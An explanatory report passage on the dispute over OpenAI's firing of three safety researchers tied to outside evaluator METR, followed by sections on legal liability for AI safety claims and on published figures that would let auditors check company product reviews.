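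OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Forlini (2026) reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct and did not link it to METR or Hugging Face, in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

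The employees give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that she had been given this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. They say she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been discussing with other companies how to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

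These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Korbak could have broken a rule about what to share with METR while doing the job OpenAI had given him. Wang's case has no obvious connection with METR, which makes it harder to explain all three dismissals as punishment for helping an outside investigator. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation "in real time," so knowing which rules were in force on the day of each message would resolve much of the dispute. By October 9 OpenAI had not disclosed the specific violations. It may have legal reasons for keeping personnel matters private, and the three have reputations to defend.

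Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now tell outside evaluators less. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. They asked OpenAI to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and to write clear rules on working with outside safety organizations. Such rules would let employees speak to auditors without guessing what might get them dismissed.

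### Legal liability for public claims

A company that misleads investors or customers about its reviews may face a lawsuit or a regulatory investigation. The former Google employee complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on these grounds. Legal cases can produce better evidence than most other checks because courts and regulators can demand internal documents.

A statement has to be specific before anyone can prove it false. "We review every generative AI product before launch" is specific enough, while "we develop AI responsibly" probably isn't. Legal risk may therefore encourage companies to make vaguer promises. A legal case about such a statement also tests whether the company told the truth about its reviews, and a company can truthfully describe a poor review process.

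### Figures that would make reviews checkable

A company could publish a few totals each year without exposing an unreleased product or a reviewer's private notes. It could still distort them, for example by splitting one product into ten easy reviews, so an outside auditor should check the totals against the company's records. The most useful figures would be:

- how many AI products and features the company launched, and how many of them reviewers examined first;
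- how many reviews ended in approval, approval with conditions, rework, refusal, or withdrawal by the product team;
- how often an executive approved a launch against the reviewers' advice;
- how many conditions the reviewers set, and how many of these the product teams had met by launch;
- how many days before the planned launch a typical product reached the reviewers;
- how many harms came to light after launch, and how many of these the reviewers had foreseen;
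- how many randomly chosen decisions an outside auditor examined again, and how many the auditor thought were wrong.
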